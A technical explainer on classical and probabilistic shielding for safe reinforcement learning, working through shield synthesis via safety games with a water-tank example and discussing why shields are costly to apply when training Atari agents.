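# Classical shielding for reinforcement learning and why it is too expensive to use when training Atari agents

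## Reinforcement learning, Atari games and safety during training

Shielding is a way of keeping a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, from taking unsafe actions. A shield sits between the agent and its environment, checks the agent's actions while the system runs, and blocks or replaces those that could break a stated safety rule. In classical shielding, engineers compute the shield before training begins, using the rule and a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from work on controllers to learning agents. It defined safe reinforcement learning as learning the best policy while satisfying the safety rule both during learning and afterwards. Satisfying the rule during learning is harder, because an agent at the start of training has not yet learned what its actions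 do.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield's guarantee holds only relative to the model, so the shield cannot protect against a hazard that the model leaves out.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, which returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action given what the agent has observed. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

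The standard mathematical model of this setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S with a starting state s₀, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected value of the return

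r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The agent does not know P. It has to find out what its actions do by taking them.

Deep Q-Networks (DQN), the first algorithm to reach human-level play in a large share of Atari games, shows how a training loop works. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, give its update rule. One turn of the loop goes like this:

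1. The agent receives the current screen s, stacked with a few earlier ones.
2. Its neural network computes Q(s, a) for every action a, an estimate of the return that would follow. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it takes a random one.
3. The game runs on under that action and returns a reward r, normally the change in score, and a new screen s′.
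4. The agent stores the record (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer of past experience.
5. The training program draws records from the buffer and changes the network's weights so that Q(s, a) moves towards r + γ · max Q̃(s′, a′). The maximum runs over the next actions a′, and Q̃ is a second copy of the network, which the program updates less often to keep learning stable.

The weights are random at first, so even the "best" action in step 2 is a guess. The same step includes random choices so that the agent explores. Without them, it could settle on the first thing that earned a few points and never discover anything better. But nothing in the loop separates a harmful action from one that is merely untried. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error* that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment will not avoid a catastrophic action until it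 has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad result.

### The Atari setting

The Atari 2600 is a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned its games into a test bed for learning agents by wrapping Stella, an open-source emulator, in a layer that reports the score and when the game ends. The console has 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of working memory, and a cartridge typically holds another 2 to 4 kilobytes of game code. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, has a palette of 128 colours, and refreshes 60 times a second. A player has 18 possible actions, made up of nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed. Some actions have no effect in many games, and for those games the software offers the agent a smaller set by default. The emulator can also save and restore its complete state, so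 a program can try a move and then undo it.

An agent normally receives the picture but not the memory. In full colour, the picture is an array of 3 × 210 × 160 = 100,800 numbers. The emulator computes each picture from the memory and a few registers and timers, but their values generally can't be recovered from the picture. For example, a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Researchers therefore often model Atari as a *partially observable* MDP, in which several different underlying states can produce the same observation. Stacking recent frames recovers some of the missing information.

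Bellemare and colleagues also trained agents on the 128 bytes of raw memory, and were surprised that these did no better than agents that worked from the image. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, found the memory so hard to interpret that they wrote their safety rules in terms of screen pixels, rewards and the life counter.

Agents usually choose an action once every few frames. With the common frame skip of four, the emulator repeats each action for four frames, so the agent makes 15 decisions per second of play. Each decision is called an environment step.

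The original console had no source of randomness, so a given sequence of actions from the same start always produces the same game. An agent can exploit this by memorising a good sequence and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues built such an agent, the Brute, which averaged 6,909 points in the game Asterix, compared with 3,501 for DQN. They then introduced sticky actions, where on each frame the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of applying the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell to 3,123. Over a four-frame step, the probability that a new action is never applied is 0.25⁴, or 1 in 256. An older method, the random no-op start, sends between 0 and 30 "do nothing" commands before the agent takes over. This varies the starting position, but the game is as predictable as before from then on. Farama's *Environments*, the current documentation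 of the software, lists a frame skip of four and 25% sticky actions as the defaults in its recommended version.

A common benchmark for training Atari agents is 200 million frames, which is 50 million environment steps, or about 38 days of play at the console's normal speed. Researchers with less computing power stop earlier. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained each agent for 10 million environment steps, or 40 million frames. In a run of that size, a shield must repeat any work it does at each decision at least ten million times.

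### Safety properties, penalties and cost limits

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Formally, any sequence of events that violates the property has a finite opening stretch that already violates it, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Alshiekh and colleagues give the examples of a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre, and a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because no finite recording can prove that the drone will never arrive.

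In the Atari game Assault, a bar at the lower right of the screen shows how hot the player's gun is. If the player fires too much in a short time, the gun overheats and the player loses a life. Giacobbe and Kroening therefore use the safety property that the gun must never overheat. A program can detect states that violate it by checking the colour of particular pixels. Every trained agent they tested violated this property, although it is easy to satisfy, since holding fire even in the last frame before overheating is enough.

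A shield for this property would not interfere while the gun is cool. Once another shot could overheat the gun, the shield would either block firing and let the agent choose among the remaining actions, or replace the shot with a harmless action. A classical shield determines when to step in from a table of safe actions, which engineers compute by solving a game between the agent and its environment. The agent can therefore avoid the violation without first experiencing it.

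The more familiar approach is to subtract points for every violation. The agent can still take any action, so it has to overheat the gun at least a few times to learn about the penalty. Even a large penalty may not stop the violations. Saunders and colleagues tested penalties in Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner for outcomes they had defined as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty above the highest return an agent could earn in an episode, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. Catastrophes became much rarer than without a penalty, but their rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games. In Pong, this was because the network forgot how bad catastrophes were after a long stretch without them, and the agent had to cause more to relearn it.

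Another difficulty, seen in Space Invaders, is specific to a common practice in Atari training. Many agents, including DQN, clip every reward to −1, 0 or +1 so that the same settings work across games. After clipping, no penalty can outweigh the points an agent can gain over an episode.

Cost limits are the other main alternative. Here the designer keeps the score as it is and adds a separate cost for unsafe events, with a ceiling on the average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as one of the most popular ways to state the problem: maximise the expected return, subject to

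E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ ξ

where cₜ is the cost at step t, γ is a discount factor for costs and ξ is the threshold. The trouble lies in the expectation. Suppose that overheating costs 1 and ξ is 0.1. Leaving the discount aside, a policy that overheats the gun once in every ten games satisfies the limit exactly. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) makes the point in general form: even the optimal solution can meet the limit while individual runs break the rule.

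Controlling an average is appropriate for wear and tear or battery use, but Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that it is wrong where any violation is a disaster, and they set the threshold to zero. Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. Existing methods handle such a strict target badly. Many combine the cost with the reward using an adjustable weight, and according to Wagner and colleagues, a small weight tends to give unsafe policies, while a large one tends to give policies too cautious to finish the task. Results on Atari are mixed. When Goodall and Belardinelli added such a cost term to DreamerV3, a strong game-playing agent, violations fell from 877,499 to 359,018 in Double Dunk but rose from 427,476 to 567,559 in Kung-Fu Master. These figures come from a single run per game, so they do not reliably show the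 size of the effect, but they give little reason to think the method is dependable.

Even a perfect solution to the zero-cost problem would apply only to the finished policy. Wagner and colleagues explicitly assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no harm, and they do not address safety during training. A classical shield applies from the first training step, when the agent's choices are worst.

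### Why count violations in a game

Safety violations in Atari games, such as letting the gun overheat in Assault, hurt nobody. Saunders and colleagues write, "In Atari there are no catastrophic actions," and researchers do not mind if an agent dies millions of times while it masters a game. They count violations because the games stand in for settings where mistakes during training have serious consequences. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the key example of an agent that has to gather its data in the real world rather than in a simulator. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) likewise motivate their Atari experiments by tasks in which experience is costly to collect and unsafe behaviour could be catastrophic.

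An agent can be trained safely in simulation and deployed only when training is finished, if the simulator is good enough. Saunders and colleagues doubt that simulators will be good enough for tasks that involve people, where safety matters most, because people's reactions are hard to simulate.

The count is a running total of violations over the whole of training, and it can be large. In Goodall and Belardinelli's longer set of experiments, Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, broke the rules for Assault 24,019 times in 10 million steps, or once every 416 decisions (roughly every 28 seconds of play). The rules for Assault also forbid getting hit.

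Atari games are an imperfect substitute for real-world safety problems. Avoiding damage often raises the score, so safety and reward may conflict less than in other settings. An emulator can also save the game's state and restore it after a failure, which a robot on a street cannot do. If anything, this should make shielding easier in games. Yet *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) still describes a technique with a well-studied theory and few applications, and Goodall and Belardinelli left existing shields out of their Atari comparison, calling them "too unwieldy to be used during training in this setting". What stops engineers from computing a classical shield for an Atari game before training begins? And why does it also take too much computation to search ahead from the current state at every step instead?

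## How a classical shield is computed

The idea of a shield comes from hardware design. Engineers often cannot prove that a large circuit always obeys its safety rules, because the circuit is too complex for verification software or because a supplier keeps the source code secret. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer et al., 2015) proposed attaching a shield to the circuit's outputs that corrects them only when they would otherwise break a rule. To build a shield, engineers need to know the rules but not the circuit's design.

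Bloem and colleagues give the example of a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green at once, both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A real controller may also respond to car sensors, pedestrian buttons, neighbouring lights and the weather, but the shield only has to track which road, if either, has green. If the farm road has green and the controller outputs green for both roads, the shield can keep green for the farm road alone or turn both lights red. Either could have been the intended output, so the shield allows for both until later outputs settle which it was. The researchers' program built this shield in a fraction of a second.

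Earlier tools for enforcing rules on running software could halt the program or delay its outputs. A traffic light must always show a signal, so its shield must correct a bad output immediately, before the next inputs arrive. Bloem and colleagues describe a state in which the next input alone determines whether a violation follows. A shield that controls only the outputs cannot prevent a violation there, so it must act earlier and keep the system out of such states.

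Alshiekh and colleagues adapted this idea to learning agents, which make errors far more often than a finished circuit. The original shield relies on errors being rare. After an error, it may alter the outputs for at most a fixed number of steps, and if another error occurs during those steps, it no longer limits its corrections. The shield at the crossing also needs no model of the traffic, because it sets the lights itself. But the safety of an agent's action depends on how the environment responds. For example, whether it is safe to close the valve on a water tank depends on how fast the water runs out. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore added a model of the environment to the computation.

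### Turning the rule into an automaton

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their method with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Once a second, an agent sets the inlet valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and a closed one lets in nothing. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, whatever the agent does. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy, so it has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. This relationship does not affect safety, so the shield is computed without it.

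Engineers state the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including G for "at every step from now on" and X for "at the next step". The rule for the tank is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

where ∧ means "and" and → means "if … then". The second line requires that whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for two more steps. The third line makes the same demand of a valve that has just opened. The logic also has operators for "eventually" and "until", which can express requirements that are not safety properties. Known algorithms check whether a formula is a safety property and, if so, translate it into a safety automaton.

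A safety automaton is a finite-state machine that reads a sequence of inputs one at a time. It has a set of states Q, a starting state q₀, a set of possible inputs Σ, a function δ that gives the next state for each state and input, and a set F ⊆ Q of safe states. A sequence satisfies the rule exactly when the automaton stays in F while reading it. For the tank, each input is an action together with a reading of the water level. Six safe states are enough, one for each length of time (one second, two seconds, or three or more) that the valve has been open or closed. If the agent closes the valve after it has been open for only one or two seconds, the automaton moves to an error state and stays there. The same happens if the level falls below 1 litre or rises above 99, which leaves a margin of one litre at each end of the tank.

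A rule that concerns only the present moment, such as the rule that the gun in Assault must never overheat, does not require such memory. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the automaton for this kind of rule has a single safe state and an error state.

### Simplifying the environment

In addition to the automaton, which describes what must not happen, computing a shield requires an abstraction that describes what can happen. For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues divide the water level into 100 bands of one litre each and make each band a state. In one second, the level can stay in its band or rise by one or two bands if the valve is open, and it can stay or fall by one band if the valve is closed. The abstraction gives the most and the least water that can flow in a second, but it contains no probabilities, so it doesn't describe how much hot water people use on a typical day.

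Formally, the abstraction is another automaton. A function f maps each real state s to a label f(s), which here is the band that contains the water level. The automaton must accept every sequence of labels and actions that the real environment can produce, but it may also accept sequences that never occur. Engineers can therefore model the tank with 100 states, even though it has infinitely many possible water levels and its exact behaviour may be unknown. They can also leave out features that do not affect safety. For a delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues give the temperature and the location of the destination as examples.

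A crude abstraction restricts the agent more than safety requires. Suppose the bands were ten litres wide. The model would no longer show where in its band the level lies, so it would have to allow for a fall of one whole band every second, even though at most one litre can flow out in that time. With 35 litres in the tank, closing the valve for three seconds would then appear to risk running it dry. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) describes this problem for continuous systems in general. When a grid of cells poorly matches how the system moves, the model has many extra transitions and the shield is overly cautious.

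### Solving the safety game

The next step is to combine the two automata. A state of the combined machine is a pair, such as "valve open for at least three seconds, level between 3 and 4 litres". The tank has 6 × 100 = 600 such pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues add two more states, for a total of 602: an error state for rule violations, and a "paradise" state for events that the abstraction rules out, such as the level jumping by ten litres in a second. Reaching paradise counts as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction.

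The agent and the environment play a game on the combined machine. On each turn, the agent picks an action a, then the environment picks an outcome l, and the game moves from state g to state δ(g, a, l). The agent loses if the game ever reaches the error state, and wins if the game goes on forever without reaching it. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case, even though the environment is not actually hostile.

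Checking only the next step is not enough. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. In the same way, a shield must keep the agent out of every state from which the environment can force a violation later on. The states that remain form the winning region W, and an algorithm finds them by elimination. It starts with F, now the set of all states in the game except the error state, and repeatedly deletes states:

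W₀ = F

Wᵢ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wᵢ : there is an action a such that δ(g, a, l) ∈ Wᵢ for every outcome l}

In each round, the algorithm keeps a state only if the agent has at least one action there that keeps the game inside the remaining set, whatever the environment does. Deleting one state can leave another without such an action, so the algorithm repeats this step until a round deletes nothing, which must happen eventually because the number of states is finite. The remaining set is the winning region W. It is a fixpoint, meaning that another round would not change it.

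Könighofer and colleagues describe the same calculation the other way round, as growing a set of dangerous states. Their example is a drone flying near buildings in a wind from the southwest. In one cell next to a building, the drone can fly north or east. Flying east takes it into the building, and if it flies north, the wind may push it northeast into a crash. The first round marks this cell as dangerous. The second adds the cells from which the wind can force a crash in two moves, and the third adds those from which it can do so in three. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

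Once the algorithm has found W, the shield follows directly. In each state g of the winning region, it allows the actions

Allowed(g) = {a : δ(g, a, l) ∈ W for every outcome l}

These sets form the table that the shield uses during training as it tracks the current state of the game. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) notes that the same solution of the game works whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses.

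Definitions differ on whether the environment or the agent moves first. The environment moves first in the formal definitions of Bloem et al. and Alshiekh et al., while the agent moves first in Könighofer et al. and in the water-tank example. If the environment moves first, the condition for surviving a round becomes "for every outcome l there is an action a", which is easier to satisfy because the agent can choose a different action for each outcome. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) notes that a system can meet more specifications when it moves second. In an example from *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* (2011), a system must switch on a signal at exactly the steps when it receives a request. It can copy the request if it moves second, but has to guess if it moves first.

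*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) explains how to convert one kind of game into the other by delaying the system's outputs by one step. The shield depends on what the agent knows when it chooses an action. If the environment's opening move reveals only the current water level, the agent must still act before it learns how much water will flow out during the next second, and both versions of the game give the same shield. If the opening move also revealed the coming outflow, the shield would allow actions that are safe only for an agent that knows the outflow in advance.

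### The water tank in numbers

Arithmetic is enough to solve the game for the tank. With the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow in and 0 to 1 flow out each second, so the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second. With the valve closed, nothing flows in, so the level falls by 0 to 1 litre per second.

Suppose the valve has been closed for at least three seconds, and the agent tries to open it when the tank holds v litres. The valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which the tank can gain up to 3 × 2 = 6 litres. The level is guaranteed to stay within the 99-litre limit only if v + 6 ≤ 99, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

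Now suppose the valve has been open for at least three seconds and the agent wants to close it. The valve must then stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank can lose up to 3 × 1 = 3 litres. A tank holding v litres is sure to keep at least 1 litre only if v − 3 ≥ 1, so the shield forbids closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues show what can go wrong if the agent closes the valve when the level is between 3 and 4 litres. At maximum outflow, the level is between 2 and 3 litres after one second and between 1 and 2 litres after two. Keeping the valve closed may then let the level fall below 1 litre, and opening it breaks the three-second rule. Less water might flow out, but the agent cannot rely on that. The algorithm therefore deletes the state "closed for two seconds, level 1 to 2" in its first round and "closed for one second, level 2 to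 3" in its second. It keeps the state "open for at least three seconds, level 3 to 4" because the agent can leave the valve open, but it no longer allows the agent to close the valve there.

The limit of 4 litres applies only to closing an open valve. If the valve has already been closed for three seconds, the agent can open it at any moment, and waiting one more second costs at most 1 litre. The shield therefore makes the agent open it only when the level is below 2 litres. The same reasoning gives the rest of the solution, treating the level as an exact number instead of a band:

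| Time in current setting | Levels in the winning region (litres) | Agent may choose "open" | Agent may choose "close" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed for 1 second | 3 to 99 | Never | Always |
| Closed for 2 seconds | 2 to 99 | Never | Always |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 1 to 99 | At 93 or below | At 2 or above |
| Open for 1 second | 1 to 95 | Always | Never |
| Open for 2 seconds | 1 to 97 | Always | Never |
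| Open for 3 seconds or more | 1 to 99 | At 97 or below | At 4 or above |

When the tank holds between 4 and 93 litres and the valve has kept its setting for three seconds, the shield allows any action. It intervenes only when the tank is nearly empty or nearly full, or when the agent tries to change the valve before the three seconds are up.

### Correctness and minimum interference

A shield built this way has two guarantees, which Bloem and colleagues had already required of shields for circuits. Correctness means the agent never violates the safety rule and always has at least one allowed action. Minimum interference means the shield blocks an action only when necessary.

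If the game starts in W, the shield keeps it out of the error state. Every state in W survived the final round of deletion, so each has at least one action that keeps the game in W whatever the environment does. The shield allows only such actions, so the game never leaves W, which does not contain the error state. If the game starts outside W, no shield can guarantee the rule, and Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirements if possible.

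Minimum interference is harder to prove, because an action that the shield blocks might have been harmless in the real environment. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore consider an imagined environment that picks at random among all the outcomes that the abstraction permits. Suppose that the shield blocks action a in state g. The abstraction must then permit some outcome of a that leads outside W, and outside W the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does. Because the rule is a safety property, the violation comes after a finite number of steps. In the imagined environment, every finite sequence of permitted outcomes has some chance of occurring, including the one that ends in a violation. This environment fits the abstraction and everything that has happened so far, so the shield cannot distinguish it from the real one. A shield that allowed a would therefore fail in at least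 one environment that fits the abstraction.

"Minimum" is thus relative to the abstraction, and a more precise abstraction might let the shield allow more actions. For a given model, however, there is a single best shield, which *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls the most permissive shield because it allows the largest set of actions in every state. It exists because correct shields can be merged. If two shields each keep the game in W, a shield that allows every action either of them allows also keeps the game in W.

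Both guarantees assume that the abstraction covers everything the real environment can do. Suppose up to 1.5 litres per second could flow out of the tank, rather than the 1 litre given in the abstraction. If the agent closed the valve at 4 litres, as the shield allows, the tank could lose 4.5 litres in the next three seconds and run dry. A fall of more than one band in a second would move the game to the paradise state and reveal that the abstraction was wrong, but this gives no protection, because the proof of correctness no longer applies once the environment has done something the abstraction rules out.

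### Allowing a small risk

A classical shield treats unlikely outcomes the same as likely ones. If a sensor or motor can fail, however rarely, the game is solved as if it will fail at the worst possible moment. The shield may then block most actions, or no shield may exist. A probabilistic shield instead allows any action whose risk is small enough.

This requires a model with probabilities, such as a Markov decision process. Let xₕ(s) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps that any policy can achieve, starting from state s. If s is itself unsafe, xₕ(s) = 1 for every h. For all other states,

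x₀(s) = 0

xₕ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₕ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and the minimum over all actions a. This is a dynamic program. It computes x₁ for every state from x₀, then x₂ from x₁, and so on up to the chosen number of steps. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₕ₋₁(s′)

which is the probability of a violation within h steps if the agent takes action a now and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if its risk is no higher than a threshold ε. In one of their examples, h is 15 and ε is 0.05. Their software stores the risks, so a user can change the threshold without repeating the calculation.

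Suppose the drone is next to the building and the wind blows it off course with probability 0.05. Over one step, flying east has a risk of 1 and flying north has a risk of 0.05. With ε = 0.05, the shield lets the drone fly north, although the same cell counts as lost in the worst-case game.

Engineers usually limit the calculation to a fixed number of steps, h, because small risks add up. An event with a tiny probability at every step will almost certainly happen eventually, so a shield that looked infinitely far ahead would be nearly as strict as a classical one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest choosing h to match the length of the mission, the life of the battery or the time that a safety procedure needs. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield of Pranger and Könighofer allows the least risky ones. Their method also handles models in which some players act at random and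 others are adversaries, and it uses the worst case instead of an average for an adversary's move.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) compares the risk of each action with the lowest risk available in that state, instead of with a fixed limit. The shield multiplies the action's risk by a number δ between 0 and 1, and blocks the action if the result is higher than the lowest risk. With δ = 0.5, for example, the agent may take up to twice the lowest risk. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has an action to take. But if the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any.

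Jansen and colleagues estimated the probabilities by watching opponents in smaller versions of the setting and counting how often they made each move when the agent was, for example, near or far away. The resulting guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of these estimates. The researchers also calculated risks on a much smaller model than the one needed for rewards. For example, a taxi earns a reward the first time it reaches a pick-up point, so a model of its rewards has to record which points it has already visited, but a model of its collisions can omit this. In their experiments, leaving out such details made the model at least ten orders of magnitude smaller.

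A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues show this with an example in which an agent makes four decisions in a row. Each time it chooses between action A, which is safe, and action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The requirement is that the probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps must be at most 0.1, so the agent can afford to take B only once. But at every step, the risk of B is

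0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

because the calculation assumes that the agent will choose A from then on. The shield therefore allows B every time. An agent that always takes it reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, more than three times the limit. Over a longer run, much smaller risks have the same effect. An agent that takes a risk of 1 in 1,000 at each of 1,000 decisions has about a 63% chance of at least one violation.

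The shield could instead block B after the agent has taken it. But it would have to restrict the agent because of past risks, even those that had turned out well, and Könighofer and colleagues note that such policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute. Blocking B from the start works in this example, but in other models the same approach can block every action even though a safe policy exists. Könighofer and colleagues therefore use the rule under which each action is judged separately, and accept its weakness.

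With a risk limit of zero, a classical shield makes every policy safe and leaves alone every policy that is already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states in which no shield can do both. Take a limit of 0.5, and suppose that a fair coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms has a 0.5 probability of disaster, so it is within the limit. A policy that takes it in both rooms is certain to end in disaster. When the agent is in one room, the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in the other. The shield must therefore either block the fatal action in at least one room, which interferes with a policy that was within the limit, or allow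 it in both, which lets through the policy that always ends in disaster. For the same reason, merging two safe shields can produce an unsafe one, which cannot happen in the classical case.

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. Their optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far, weighting each risk by the probability of reaching that point, and restricts the agent to the safest actions if its next choice would take the total over the limit. This works well in the four-step example, where taking B once uses up the allowance of 0.1. Taking B again would bring the total to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the shield blocks it. The shield fails in the example with two rooms because it assumes that the agent would have acted safely in the room it did not enter. Their pessimistic shield assumes the opposite and is always safe, but in their experiments it allowed only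 the actions that a classical shield would allow.

They also show how to build a shield between these extremes from records of past behaviour. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. The program then considers the other choices in the records one at a time, each together with the full history that led to it. It adds a choice only if the riskiest policy that the shield would then allow still respects the limit. The shield is therefore safe at every stage, but it can need a very large number of recorded histories before it gives the agent much freedom.

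## How a shield works with a learning agent

A finished shield is a table that lists the allowed actions for each state of the safety game. Engineers can use it as a pre-shield, which removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or as a post-shield, which checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

### Before or after the agent's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe both placements, under the names "preemptive" and "post-posed" shielding. With a pre-shield, one environment step goes like this:

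1. The shield looks up its current state in the table and outputs the set of allowed actions.
2. The agent picks an action from this set.
3. The environment carries out the action and returns a reward and a new observation.
4. The shield uses the action and the observation to work out its next state.

In software, the set of allowed actions is a mask, a list with a 1 for each allowed action and a 0 for each blocked one. A deep Q-learning agent takes the allowed action with the highest Q(s, a), and its random exploratory actions also come from the allowed set. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, apply the mask to the network's raw scores before turning them into probabilities, so blocked actions get probability zero. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) cites a proof by Huang and Ontañón that masking the raw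 scores does not bias the gradient. It also describes how, without masks, training the network to avoid an action where it is invalid can suppress valid actions in other states, because the update spreads through features the states share.

With a post-shield, the agent chooses from all actions:

1. The agent picks an action a.
2. The shield looks up a in the table. If the table allows a, the shield passes it on. Otherwise, the shield sends an allowed action a′ in its place.
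3. The environment carries out the action it receives and returns a reward and a new observation.
4. The agent receives these, together with the name of the action that the environment carried out, and updates its policy.

The designer has to decide how the shield picks a′. Pranger and Könighofer suggest a fixed harmless action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the allowed action with the highest Q-value. Alshiekh and colleagues instead let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. For example, an agent playing Assault might rank "fire" first and "move left" second. If the gun is about to overheat, the shield blocks the shot and moves the player left. The shield picks an action outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe. Ranking all the actions gives the same result as choosing the best action under a mask.

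A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. Könighofer and colleagues note that deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, both have versions that do. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm and can also protect an agent that has already been trained.

Experiments have given conflicting results about which placement works better. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that pre-shielded agents outperformed post-shielded ones on simulated systems such as a cruise control and an oil pump. In the benchmarks of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replacing unsafe actions worked better than masking them.

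### The reward for a replaced action

When a post-shield replaces a with a′, the reward r results from a′, so the agent can update its estimate for a′ as usual. It is less obvious what the agent should learn about a, the action it chose, and Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options.

Suppose the gun in Assault is one shot away from overheating. The agent chooses to fire, the shield substitutes "do nothing", and the score does not change. Under the first option, the agent records a penalty for firing, say −1. It then learns that firing is bad in this state, although the gun has never overheated. But the penalty does not guarantee that the final policy never chooses an unsafe action, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

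Under the second option, the agent records the actual reward of 0 for firing. Firing and doing nothing have the same reward and lead to the same next state, so their Q-values approach the same number and the agent does not learn to prefer the safe action. This does no harm while the shield is active, but if engineers removed the shield, the agent might well fire.

Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield chose, because crediting it to the agent's original choice can disrupt the link between actions and rewards. If the agent makes no update for the rejected action, that action's Q-value depends on what the network has learned in other states, so the agent could still choose it if the shield were removed.

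An agent that ranks several actions can make more than one update from a single step. If it ranks three actions and all of them are unsafe, it can update its estimates for those three and for the action the shield chose instead.

The second option loses information, because the agent cannot distinguish an unsafe action from its replacement. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this problem action aliasing. They study continuous actions, such as steering angles, where the safety mechanism moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Many unsafe actions are then replaced by the same safe action and earn the same reward, however far they were from being safe. A common remedy is to penalize the agent in proportion to the size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues cite work in which agents with such penalties often outperformed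 agents with a constant penalty or none.

### Why learning still converges

Some learning algorithms are proven to converge to an optimal policy in any Markov decision process. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these proofs still hold when a shield changes the effects of the agent's actions, because the shield can be treated as part of the environment.

Let s be the state of the environment, q the state of the shield, and c(s, q, a) the action that the shield passes on when the agent chooses a. The shield and the environment together then have states (s, q) and transition probabilities

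P′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, c(s, q, a), s′)

where q′ is the state that the shield moves to next. This is again a Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on every such process also converges here. With a pre-shield the argument is simpler still, since the new process is the old one with the unsafe actions removed and the shield's state added.

The argument holds only if the shield's corrections do not change over time. If the shield picks replacements at random, it must always use the same probabilities in the same situation. The agent must also be able to observe the shield's state. In the water tank, for instance, the shield may block "close" because the valve opened only a second ago, which the agent cannot tell from the water level alone.

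Könighofer and colleagues mention shields that loosen their risk threshold as the agent becomes more skilled. The proof does not cover these shields while the threshold is still changing. It also does not give a convergence guarantee to algorithms that lack one, and deep Q-networks have no general proof of convergence, with or without a shield.

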